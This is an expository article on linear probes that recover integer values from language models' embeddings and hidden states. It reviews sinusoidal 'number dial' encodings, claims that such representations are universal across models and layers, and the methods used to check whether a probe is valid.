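# Universal linear probes for numbers in language models, and whether the models' representations converge

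## Numbers, hidden states and probes

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, and computes the next piece of text from them. A linear probe is a simple function that researchers train on vectors from the finished model to recover some property of the text. Here the property is the value of an integer, so researchers use probes to test whether the vector a model produces for "437" contains enough information to recover 437, and in what form. Since 2024, several groups have reported that it does, that the form resembles a set of waves, and that models from different developers represent numbers in nearly the same way. The best-known statement of the last claim is in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (2025), by Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues. They call both the representations and the probes universal, a word that can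 refer to claims of very different strength.

### How "437" enters a model

Before any other computation, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. It treats numbers like any other text unless its designers arrange otherwise. GPT-3's tokenizer gave tokens to frequent character strings, so 710 could have its own token while 711 had none (Singh and Strouse, 2024, *Tokenization counts*). Most later designers chose one of two regular schemes. Llama 3 has a number token, a single vocabulary item, for every integer from 0 to 999, so "437" is one token. Mistral and Qwen use one token per digit, so "437" becomes "4", "3", "7". According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models use the same scheme as Llama 3.

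A token's position in the vocabulary doesn't indicate its numerical value. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that in Llama 3's vocabulary, "9" is entry 24 and "10" is entry 605. If the model represents the fact that 10 follows 9, it must have learned this in training.

Above 999, the two schemes look more alike. Llama 3.1 8B splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), so 43712 becomes "437" and "12", and the token "437" stands for 43,700. The grouping also affects accuracy. Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5 added seven- to nine-digit numbers correctly 75.6% of the time with the default grouping, and 97.8% of the time when they inserted commas to make the groups line up from the right. Much of the work on number probes avoids this complication by using only numbers from 0 to 999 and models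 with number tokens. As a result, many of the models being compared already receive numbers in similar ways.

### From tokens to hidden states

The model's first step is a lookup. Each token has an input embedding, one vector that training has fixed and that is the same in every sentence. After that the vector passes through a stack of layers, and its value after a given layer is the hidden state at that token's position. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the update as

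$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, which draws on the hidden states at this position and all earlier ones. The term $m$ comes from a small network, the multilayer perceptron, which works on this position alone. Each layer therefore adds something to the vector rather than replacing it. In the Llama model of *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) the vector has 4,096 entries.

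If a model has a single token for 437, that token's embedding is specific to 437. Mistral splits numbers into digits, so the embedding at the last position is that of "7", the same as in 917, and only attention can bring in information about the 4 and the 3. Llama 2 also splits numbers into digits. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), who studied both models in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, therefore used the hidden state at a number's last digit. Levy and Geva (2024) did the same in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, and left the earliest layers out of their averages because a model needs a few layers to combine a number's tokens.

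A probe can also target a number that isn't written at that position. In "437 + 25 =", the hidden state at the equals sign might contain 437, 25 or the sum, 462. Zhu and colleagues trained separate probes for the two inputs and for the model's answer. Probe accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the layer, position and target.

### Linear probes

Write $x$ for a hidden state or an embedding. A regression probe predicts a quantity by

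$$\hat{y} = a \cdot x + b$$

that is, it multiplies each entry of $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds an offset $b$. Training means choosing $a$ and $b$ so that the predictions come close to the true values on a set of examples. Zhu and colleagues minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), and they predict the base-2 logarithm of the number, because their numbers run from two digits to ten. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses the same recipe.

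Such a probe must be very precise to recover a number exactly. If it predicts the value itself, its output must be within half a unit of 437 to round correctly. On the logarithmic scale, 437 is about 8.771, and half a unit is less than 0.002.

A classification probe has a list of labels and computes a score for each one:

$$s_k = w_k \cdot x + c_k$$

The prediction is the label $k$ with the highest score. The labels can be the ten possible last digits or, more generally, the remainders after division by some $T$, which *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses to test number embeddings. They can also be all the integers from 0 to 999. Both kinds of probe are kept linear in $x$ because a more powerful function might compute the number from information scattered across the vector, and its success would then be evidence more about the probe than about the vector.

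### Why the test numbers must be new

Researchers fit a probe on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its accuracy on another, the test set. With numbers, it matters a great deal what appears in only one of the two sets.

Llama 3 has 1,000 number tokens, one per integer, and a linear regression on their input embeddings has 4,096 weights. Because it has more weights than examples, the regression can fit any labels, even random ones, as long as the embeddings are linearly independent. Perfect accuracy on the training numbers is therefore no evidence that the embeddings encode numeric value, so the probe has to be tested on integers left out of training. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) divides the integers into 20 parts and holds out each part in turn for testing. As a check, it repeats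 the procedure on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings, where a probe should find nothing, and the probes score zero.

The mistake is easier to make with hidden states, because one number can occur in thousands of prompts. If 437 appears in both training and test prompts, the probe can learn to recognise it without learning where it lies among the other integers. Zhu and colleagues split their data 80/10/10, with 1,000 entries for each length of number. Only 90 two-digit numbers exist, so a split by entry puts nearly all of them on both sides. The problem hardly arises for ten-digit numbers.

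The difficulty of the test also depends on the tokenizer. Levy and Geva trained on 1,800 of the first 2,000 integers and held out 200. In Mistral, a held-out 437 still ends in the token "7", which also ends training numbers such as 17 and 927, so predicting the last digit is almost trivial. In Llama 3, 437 is a single token that was absent from the probe's training data, so the probe can succeed only if the model's training has given that token's vector some regular relation to the vectors of other numbers.

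The classifier over whole integers has trouble with held-out numbers, though. If 437 never occurs in training, the weights $w_{437}$ are never fitted. Computing each label's weights from the integer itself solves this, but it requires a code for integers.

### Numbers on circles

Picture a dial with ten marks, 36° apart, for the digits 0 to 9. The last digit of 437 puts the hand at 7 × 36° = 252°, which is the point with cosine −0.31 and sine −0.95. The numbers 7, 17 and 997 share that point, and 9 sits next to 0, as it should when counting rolls over. The general rule for a period $T$ is

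$$\phi_T(n) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

Both coordinates are necessary because the cosine alone is −0.31 for last digits of both 3 and 7. Dials with longer periods turn more slowly, and their values for 437 are as follows.

| Period | Remainder of 437 | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Step from one integer to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 36° |
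| 100 | 37 | 133.2° | −0.68 | 0.73 | 3.6° |
| 1000 | 437 | 157.3° | −0.92 | 0.39 | 0.36° |

The slowest dial could identify any integer below 1,000 by itself if there were no noise, but neighbouring integers are only about a third of a degree apart on it, so any noise mixes them up. Suppose the number is 437 and we can read each angle only to within 10°. The period-1000 dial narrows the number to between 410 and 464. The period-100 dial narrows the last two digits to between 35 and 39, which leaves 435 to 439. The period-10 dial gives a last digit of 7, so the six imprecise coordinates together identify the number exactly. In *FoNE*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025) built number embeddings by hand this way, with two coordinates per digit, and gave the same reason for using several periods.

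A linear probe can read such a dial if the dial lies in some plane of the hidden state. One regression recovers the cosine and another the sine, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* trains such a pair for each period up to 150. To find the digit, the probe scores each of the ten marks by multiplying the recovered cosine and sine by the mark's own cosine and sine and adding the two products. The mark with the highest score gives the digit. For 437, the mark 7 scores 1, the marks 6 and 8 score 0.81, and the mark 2, directly opposite 7, scores −1. Each score is linear in the hidden state, so this is an ordinary linear classifier whose label weights are sines and cosines. The same formula gives the weights for integers missing from the training set. The sinusoidal probe of Kadlčík and colleagues uses this idea and combines many periods at once.

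A linear regression that predicts the value directly does badly on the same vectors. Any weighted sum of the cosine and sine of one period is another wave of that period, and a wave does not rise steadily from 0 to 999. A poor regression result is therefore weak evidence that the vectors don't encode the number.

Real models are less tidy than the three dials. Fu and colleagues find that the prominent periods in number embeddings are 2, 5 and 10. Periods 2 and 5 together determine the last digit. For example, 437 is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, so it must end in 7. But 437 and 447 fall at the same point in all three periods, so something else must encode the tens and hundreds digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark fit hidden states for the numbers 0 to 99 with what they call a generalized helix, which combines a line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Levy and Geva instead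 fit a separate ten-mark dial to each digit.

These last two descriptions are hard to tell apart, because a probe designed for digit dials would also succeed on a clean period-100 circle. On a dial for the tens digit, 437 sits at the mark for 3, which is 108°, while on the period-100 circle it sits at 133.2°. A linear map can rotate the whole period-100 circle back by 16.2°, and every number then lies nearer to the mark for its own tens digit than to any other mark.

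### Three things called "universal"

In the weakest sense, a probe is universal if the same kind of probe, such as a sinusoidal one, works on many models when researchers train it separately on each. Because the probe can fit the circles wherever they lie in each model, success shows that each model has a structure of the right type somewhere. It doesn't show whether that structure lies in the same directions in different models, or whether their circles have the same relative sizes.

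A cross-layer probe is a single probe that also works on layers of the same model other than those it was trained on. Its success is evidence of consistency between the layers of one model. Some consistency is likely because each layer adds its update to the vector it receives from the previous layer.

A cross-model probe, which is trained on one model and then applied to another, is universal in the strong sense. Often it cannot be applied directly because the two models' hidden states differ in length. Even when the lengths match, the axes have no common meaning across separate training runs. Researchers generally have to fit an alignment map first, which is a function (usually linear plus an offset) that converts one model's hidden states into the other's. A good result may then be partly due to the map.

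Štefánik and colleagues trained separate probes for each model. They also tested probes across layers, and for some of these tests they trained on all layers but one. The phrase "universal probes for each LLM" in the abstract of their first version, from October 2025, means one probe per model. The paper appeared at ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, in July 2026 under a new title, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. In the new abstract, they still call the representations universal but no longer mention universal probes. Their evidence across models consists of similarity scores between input embeddings and agreement on the dominant frequencies, rather than probe results. It covers three model families, all of which have number tokens for 0 to 999.

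Representational convergence is the tendency of separately trained models to arrange their vectors for the same items in the same way, apart from differences such as a rotation of the axes. For numbers, it can range from waves of the same periods in every model to layouts so similar that a probe trained on one model works on another. The Platonic representation hypothesis extends the idea to representations in general. The evidence on numbers comes from decoding within single models, similarity scores between models, attempts to use one model's probe on another, training runs that vary the data or architecture, and interventions that alter a hidden state and record the effect on the model's answer.

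## Decoding numbers within one model

Researchers decoded numbers from word vectors before today's language models existed. Zhu and colleagues credit *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), by Wallace, Wang and colleagues, with detecting numeracy in the fixed word vectors of that period, called static word embeddings. For large language models, the reported precision went from rough to almost exact between 2024 and 2025. A better probe explains part of the improvement. Some may also come from a narrower task, because the later experiments mainly use the integers from 0 to 999, and only models that have a token for each of them.

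### A regression on the logarithm

Zhu and colleagues generated 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits, with both numbers in a problem equally long. They ran the problems through Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B and saved the hidden states at every layer. For each layer they fitted separate ridge regressions for the two input numbers, read at their last digits, and for the model's answer, read at the last token of the prompt. Each regression chooses weights $w$ and an offset $c$ to minimise

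$$\sum_i \left(\log_2 x_i - w\cdot h_i - c\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state for the number $x_i$ and $\lambda$, which sets the penalty on large weights, is 0.1.

The predicted logarithms correlate very strongly with the true ones at every layer, including the first, and slightly less strongly in the late layers. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions fall within 1% of the true value once converted back into ordinary numbers.

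The two results are compatible because the numbers cover a wide range. Their base-2 logarithms run from about 3.3 to 33.2, while an error of 1% is only 0.014 on that scale. A probe that used only the number of digits could predict the average logarithm for each length. If the numbers are spread evenly within each length, this probe would account for about 99% of the variance, but only about 1% of its predictions would be within 1% of the true number. A high correlation on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a hidden state encodes a number's value rather than its length.

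At the earliest layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe behaves much like this length-only probe. Its predictions for the first number form horizontal bands because numbers of the same length get similar predictions whatever their value. By layer 10 the predictions follow the true values closely, and by layer 30 they are noisy again. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first estimates a number's size from its token count and then refines the estimate. The bands fit that conjecture, although they show only what a linear regression can extract at each layer.

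The remaining error may arise because the model encodes numbers imprecisely, or because it encodes them precisely in a form that a linear regression can't recover. To test the second possibility, Zhu and colleagues trained small neural networks with 256 intermediate units on the same hidden states. These nonlinear probes did no better than the linear ones, and the researchers concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so.

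The test does not support so strong a conclusion. For a hidden state with 4,096 entries, such a network has about a million weights, but the training set has only 7,200 problems. If the model encoded the number as angles on several circles, the network would have to learn from those few examples how to combine the angles into one steadily rising value. Its failure to beat the regression therefore rules out little more than an easily learned nonlinear code.

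The study's other results are also consistent with the probes recovering rough magnitude. Subtraction problems produced similar curves. Probes could recover each input number at every later position in the prompt, though less accurately at the last token. They did no better on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than on the 7-billion-parameter version, but did better on every metric on Mistral, the best of the three models at addition. This suggests a link between probe performance and arithmetic skill, but three models are too few to establish one.

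*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* tests whether a linear classifier can tell which of two numbers is larger when they are in different notations, such as 4.4 × 10² and 437. On held-out data from seven open models, the classifier was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. Ranking two numbers needs far less precision than recovering either of them, so this result is consistent with the regressions' poor recovery of exact values.

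### Four probes for one vector per integer

Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that the form of the probe was the problem. They studied only input embeddings, in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model has a token for every integer from 0 to 999, so its dataset is just 1,000 vectors.

The researchers compared four probes by cross-validation, holding out 50 of the integers in each of 20 rounds:

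$$f_{\text{lin}}(x) = a\cdot x + b$$

$$f_{\text{loglin}}(x) = \exp(a\cdot x + b) - 1$$

$$f_{\text{bin}}(x) = (W_{\text{out}}B)^{T}(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

$$f_{\text{sin}}(x) = (W_{\text{out}}S)^{T}(W_{\text{in}}x)$$

The linear and log-linear probes are regressions. Each outputs one value, which the researchers round to the nearest integer. The log-linear probe is close to the one that Zhu and colleagues used, but also subtracts 1 so that the number 0 has a finite logarithm.

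The binary and sinusoidal probes are classifiers that score 1,000 integers and predict the one with the highest score. Both use a learned matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ to compress the embedding into 100 features. A second learned matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$, converts a fixed code for each integer into another 100 features. The integer's score is the dot product of the two sets of features. In the binary probe, the code is the integer written in base 2, so the code for 437 is 0110110101. In the sinusoidal probe, the code is a list of sines and cosines of the integer at preset frequencies.

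The classifiers chose among only the training integers during training but among all 1,000 integers during testing, where a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

The sinusoidal probe beat the other three on almost every model and recovered the integers with near-perfect accuracy. In Llama 3 1B, it decoded 996 of 1,000 tokens correctly, missing only 0, 4, 977 and 999. A regression on the same embeddings did much worse, so easier numbers alone don't explain the improvement over Zhu and colleagues' result.

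The sinusoidal probe has at least 100 times as many weights as the regressions, but size alone doesn't explain its better performance, because the binary probe has an input matrix of the same size and still does worse. The two probes aren't perfectly matched, since a binary code for these integers has only ten entries and so restricts the probe more than a long list of waves does.

The binary probe may be weak because some binary digits are hard to decode. Its score for an integer is the sum of one term for each 1 in the integer's code, so choosing the highest score amounts to making about ten yes-or-no decisions, one per digit. The last digit separates odd numbers from even ones, which a wave of period 2 makes easy. The next digit follows the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, which repeats every four integers. Text written in base 10 gives a model little reason to learn a period of 4, and the prominent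 periods Fu and colleagues found in number embeddings were 2, 5 and 10.

### What the dispute over "linear" is about

Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting the finding that language models encode numbers linearly. Yet their own probe is linear in the embedding. Write $S_n$ for the list of sines and cosines that encodes the integer $n$. The score of $n$ is then

$$s_n = (W_{\text{out}}S_n)\cdot(W_{\text{in}}x) = (W_{\text{in}}^{T}W_{\text{out}}S_n)\cdot x = w_n\cdot x$$

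After training, $w_n$ is a fixed list of weights, and the score is a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. The sine waves describe how the weights change from one integer to the next and are not applied to the embedding. The only nonlinear step is picking the highest score, as in any classifier.

The disagreement is about a stronger property, which one could call a number line. This is a single direction in the vector space along which the value, or its logarithm, rises at a steady rate. A regression succeeds only if such a direction exists. A linear classifier can also decode numbers from a number line if each label has its own offset, because the score $n\hat{y} - n^2/2$ is highest for the integer $n$ nearest to the regression output $\hat{y}$. But the classifier can decode numbers from circles too, which a regression can't. Its success is therefore compatible with a number line, a set of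 circles, or a mixture.

The two papers contradict each other less than Kadlčík and colleagues suggest. Kadlčík and colleagues studied input embeddings of single tokens, while Zhu and colleagues studied different models and used hidden states for numbers that the tokenizer had split into digits. Also, one vector could well contain both structures, as in the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted, which has a line through it as well as circles. If the line encoded magnitude only roughly and the circles encoded the exact integer, a regression would have high correlation but low accuracy, as Zhu and colleagues observed.

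What the sinusoidal result does refute is the inference from an imprecise regression to an imprecise representation, at least for input embeddings.

### OLMo 2 32B

The sinusoidal probe performed poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, and two other checks suggest that this is because the model's number embeddings fit the assumed wave pattern poorly, rather than because of an unlucky training run of the probe. Kadlčík and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the number embeddings along those directions in order of value. The plots showed fairly regular waves for most models but little regularity for OLMo 2 32B. The researchers also computed the strength of each frequency. A few frequencies dominate in the other models, while the frequencies that are weak in those models contribute noticeably more in OLMo 2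 32B.

Yet OLMo 2 32B is good at arithmetic. The researchers asked the models to add pairs of numbers below 500 and subtract pairs below 1,000, without giving them any worked examples. These are the error rates for the OLMo 2 series.

| Model | Errors in addition | Errors in subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |

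Of the eight models in the full comparison, only Phi 4 made fewer addition errors than OLMo 2 32B, so accurate addition does not require a clear sinusoidal pattern in the input embeddings. The embeddings of different numbers, such as 437 and 438, have to be distinguishable, but later layers could in principle build whatever numerical structure they need from arbitrary, distinct vectors. OLMo 2 32B's embeddings might also encode value in a regular form that none of the four probes can express.

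The exception weakens the case for universality. OLMo 2 32B has number tokens, like every other model in the study, and the 13-billion-parameter model in the same family shows the usual waves. So a model can have number tokens, and belong to a family where the pattern occurs, without showing the pattern itself. Kadlčík and colleagues say that the exception calls into question how far earlier conclusions about Fourier structure generalise. They also list a limitation of their probe, which is that it requires advance knowledge of the structure it is meant to find.

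### A probe that learns its waves

Štefánik and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, probed hidden states instead of input embeddings and changed the probe. In the older version, $W_{\text{out}}$ can blend all the fixed waves into each feature. With enough waves, a blend can take almost any shape across the integers, including one that fits the training integers but is useless on the others. The new probe, param-sin, allows only one wave per feature, but that wave is learned during training.

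It follows naturally from reading a dial. For a dial with period $T$, let $\hat{c}$ and $\hat{s}$ be the cosine and sine that a linear map recovers from the hidden state. The score for the integer $n$ is

$$\hat{c}\,\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T} + \hat{s}\,\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

A cosine is a sine shifted by a quarter turn, so both terms have the form of a feature multiplied by $\sin(fn + \varphi)$. They share the frequency $f = 2\pi/T$ and differ in the phase $\varphi$, which is $\pi/2$ for the cosine and 0 for the sine. To combine several dials, one adds their scores, with a weight $a$ for how much each wave should count. The param-sin probe keeps this form and drops the requirement that anyone choose the dials:

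$$s_n = \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j\, z_j\, \sin(f_j n + \varphi_j), \qquad z = W_{\text{in}}x$$

Here $z_j$ is the $j$-th of $d$ features that the probe extracts from the hidden state $x$. Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and each wave's amplitude $a_j$, frequency $f_j$ and phase $\varphi_j$. If the hidden state encodes the number $m$ perfectly on a dial of period $T$, that dial's contribution to the score of $n$ is proportional to $\cos(2\pi(n-m)/T)$. This is highest at $n = m$ and at every other integer a whole number of periods from $m$. When several dials have different periods, their peaks coincide at $m$ but rarely elsewhere.

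A small version can be worked out by hand. Take six features, a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 10, 100 and 1000, with every amplitude set to 1. Suppose that the number in the text is 437 and that the features extracted from the hidden state are slightly wrong:

- for period 10, −0.40 and −0.90 (the exact values are −0.31 and −0.95);
- for period 100, −0.60 and 0.80 (exactly, −0.68 and 0.73);
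- for period 1000, −0.90 and 0.43 (exactly, −0.92 and 0.39).

Taken alone, the slowest dial now points to 429, and the period-100 dial points to a remainder of 35. The score for 437 is the sum of each feature multiplied by the corresponding exact cosine or sine for 437. Period 10 contributes (−0.40)(−0.31) + (−0.90)(−0.95), or about 0.98. The same calculation gives the other periods' contributions and the other candidates' scores.

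| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 437 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.97 |
| 436 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| 427 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 2.85 |
| 337 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 2.81 |
| 447 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 2.71 |

The integer 437 scores highest even though two of the three dials, read separately, point to other values. The closest alternatives each differ from it in one digit, and each scores lower mainly because of the dial sensitive to that digit. Doubling the amplitudes for period 10 would widen the lead over 436 from 0.12 to 0.25 and leave the lead over 427 unchanged.

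Restricting each feature to one wave greatly reduces the number of parameters. With 100 features, a classifier that learned separate weights for every integer would need 100,000 parameters. The param-sin probe needs only 300, because it learns an amplitude, a frequency and a phase for each feature. These parameters also fix the weights for integers that never appeared in training, so any success on those integers depends on the hidden states continuing the same waves.

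Some training choices affect how to interpret a fitted probe. Štefánik and colleagues start the frequencies at evenly spaced values between 0 and $\pi/4$, so every wave begins with a period of at least 8. A wave can reach a period of 2 or 5 only if training changes its frequency. They also penalise large amplitudes, because they found that a probe with few active waves generalises better to held-out numbers. The waves in a successful probe are therefore enough to decode the numbers, but the model's own representation may contain others.

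### Numbers in ordinary sentences

Earlier experiments had used bare tokens or arithmetic prompts. Štefánik and colleagues took numbers from existing texts in four domains: recipes, dates in legal documents, mathematical problems and medical classifications. The numbers in recipes are quantities, but those in the medical classifications are parts of diagnostic codes, so the collection tests whether a model represents the integer even when its size has no meaning.

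Each layer of six models from three families had its own probe, and the training, validation and test sets contained different numbers. Both sinusoidal probes, the older one and param-sin, exceeded 80% accuracy in all but two cases and 90% in most. The types of probe from earlier work did worse on the same hidden states. This is fairer than comparing results across the original papers, because every probe was tested on the same models, numbers and contexts. These results extend the finding about input embeddings to hidden states, at least for single-token numbers. However, probes trained only on synthetic arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences.

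The paper treats probe accuracy as a lower bound on how accurately a layer represents the number. This is reasonable for held-out numbers, because a better probe might recover more, and this one can't succeed on unseen integers unless the vectors have some regularity.

Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. The first layer probably doesn't lack the information, since Kadlčík and colleagues had recovered the integers almost perfectly from input embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues point instead to how widely each layer spreads the information. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the trained probe has very few weights of noticeable size, which suggests that a few features contain the whole number. In the first and last layers, the probe uses many more features. The researchers suggest that these features are also used to process ordinary language, which would make the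 number harder to isolate in real sentences.

They also suggest why the layers differ. Training rewards a model for giving one next token a much higher probability than all the others, and spreading a number over many features may make the tokens easier to separate at the input and output. The middle layers are under no such direct pressure. This remains a conjecture, and the pattern varies between models. OLMo 2 7B and Phi 4 also spread numbers over many features in their middle layers.

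### One probe, many layers

A separate probe for each layer can succeed even if each layer stores numbers in its own way. To find out whether the layers of Llama 3.2 1B store numbers in the same way, Štefánik and colleagues measured the accuracy of each layer's probe on all the other layers. The probes worked very well on both neighbouring and distant layers, again with the exception of the first and last.

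A probe trained on one layer may rely on some peculiarity of that layer, so the researchers also trained probes on all layers but one and tested them on the remaining layer, using numbers the probes had not seen. Accuracy was close to 100% at the intermediate layers of all six models. This is the strongest evidence so far that a single probe can work across a model's layers, though the researchers still trained separate probes for each model.

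How surprising is the transfer? Applying the probe's input matrix to both sides of the formula for a layer's update gives

$$W_{\text{in}}h^{l} = W_{\text{in}}h^{l-1} + W_{\text{in}}(a^{l} + m^{l})$$

where $a^{l}$ and $m^{l}$ are again the contributions of attention and the multilayer perceptron. If these contributions are small in the directions that the probe uses, its features hardly change from one layer to the next. The same probe will then work on both layers, even if the layers in between do nothing with the number. The form of the probe helps as well. It has no offsets, so if a hidden state grows by some factor from one layer to another, all 1,000 scores grow by that factor and the winner stays the same. A regression's output would drift.

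Štefánik and colleagues agree that most of the consistency arises because the hidden state is carried forward in this way. They add that a model doesn't have to preserve the waves, and cite earlier work by Mickus and colleagues, which found that input tokens tend to have little influence on upper-layer representations.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on a middle layer fails on the first layer, so the model must do more than carry the number forward as the input embedding encodes it. The early layers seem to re-encode the number in the hidden state in a form that persists through the middle layers but not into the last one. On synthetic arithmetic prompts, the Llama models again showed a sharp division between the embeddings and the intermediate hidden states, while OLMo 2 1B showed the weakest transfer across layers of any model tested.

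In Llama 3.2 1B, probes on the separate parts of a layer can still decode the number from various components of the attention mechanism, but attention's final output largely breaks the sinusoidal pattern. The multilayer perceptron that follows restores much of it. A layer's computations therefore depart from the shared form partway through, while the hidden state that bypasses them keeps the number readable from one layer to the next.

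## What probe accuracy does and does not show

A probe's accuracy depends on the model's vectors, the probe itself, the test numbers, the prompts around them and how researchers score predictions. A probe can therefore be accurate for reasons other than an encoding of numeric value, or inaccurate because it was badly chosen. Researchers who decoded grammar from language models ran into several of these problems first, and those studying numbers have adopted some of their remedies.

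### Memorised labels

A regression on 1,000 number embeddings has enough weights to fit any labels, so researchers test it on held-out numbers. But this test doesn't show how much the probe could have memorised. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure that.

"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" studies ELMo, a language model from 2018, using probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For comparison, its control task gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "love" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

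| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large network could have got most of its accuracy by memorising words. The linear classifier memorises less, though 71.2% is a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe.

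As Hewitt and Liang point out, a probe can learn a word's random tag in a control task only if the word occurred in its training data. On held-out numbers the probe can only guess, so its control accuracy should fall to chance, about 0.1% for 1,000 integers. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, is then practically the same as accuracy on the real task. A control task therefore adds little to a test on held-out numbers.

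Kadlčík and colleagues obtained zero scores on random vectors and shuffled embeddings, which fits this reasoning. The shuffled embeddings are the stricter comparison because they keep the same set of vectors, including the circles they form, but assign each vector to the wrong integer. The zero score there shows that circles alone aren't enough and that the numbers have to lie on them in order. But any probe, however powerful, should fail on held-out items with shuffled labels, so this check can reveal a leak between training and test data but not whether the probe is simple.

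Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. But vectors that make a word's identity easy to read also make random tags easy to learn.

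*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises the related objection that the best possible model for a control task just memorises each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words, which makes the control task very different from the real one. A probe can identify numbers very easily, since each number token has its own vector. Low selectivity on numbers that appear in both training and test data would therefore be hard to interpret.

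The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. So a small difference in accuracy between layers is weak evidence about which one encodes a property better, unless the test items are new.

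### How much data a probe needs

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one had to learn far more than the other. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this difference in bits. Suppose two people both have the vectors, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as short a message as possible. If a simple rule links the vectors to the labels, the message can be short, because a probe trained on the first few labels predicts the rest.

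In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Both people train the same probe on everything sent so far, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. The total length is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on those labels. The first block costs the full $\log_2 K$ bits per label because no probe exists yet.

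Encoding the labels of 1,000 integers without a probe takes 9.97 bits per label, or about 9,966 bits in total. Suppose a probe gives all labels equal probability for the first 100 integers, then learns the rule and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9. It would need 0.15 bits for each later label and about 1,130 bits in total. A second probe that learns the rule equally well, but only after 800 integers, would need about 8,000 bits. The two probes would have the same accuracy if they were trained on 950 of the integers and tested on the remaining 50.

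Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. With ELMo's word vectors before context is added, the random tags took far more effort to learn than the real ones, with description lengths of 267 and 163 kilobits. The probe was still more accurate on the random tags, 96.3% against 93.7%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode them better. When the researchers varied the probe's settings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 out of 10 cases and description length in none.

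When the layers above ELMo's word vectors were replaced with random weights, a probe's accuracy for part-of-speech labels on the first of these layers fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the description length rose from 209 to 273 kilobits. A probe can therefore remain surprisingly accurate even when the network's upper layers have learned nothing.

Comparing probe accuracy with a random-weight baseline matters more for some tokenizers than for others. If an untrained model has one random vector per integer, the vector for a held-out number contains no information about its value. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, even an untrained model has the vector for "7" at the end of 437, and a probe could recover the last digit from it. A random-weight baseline would therefore be useful for models such as Llama 2 and Mistral, which split numbers into digits.

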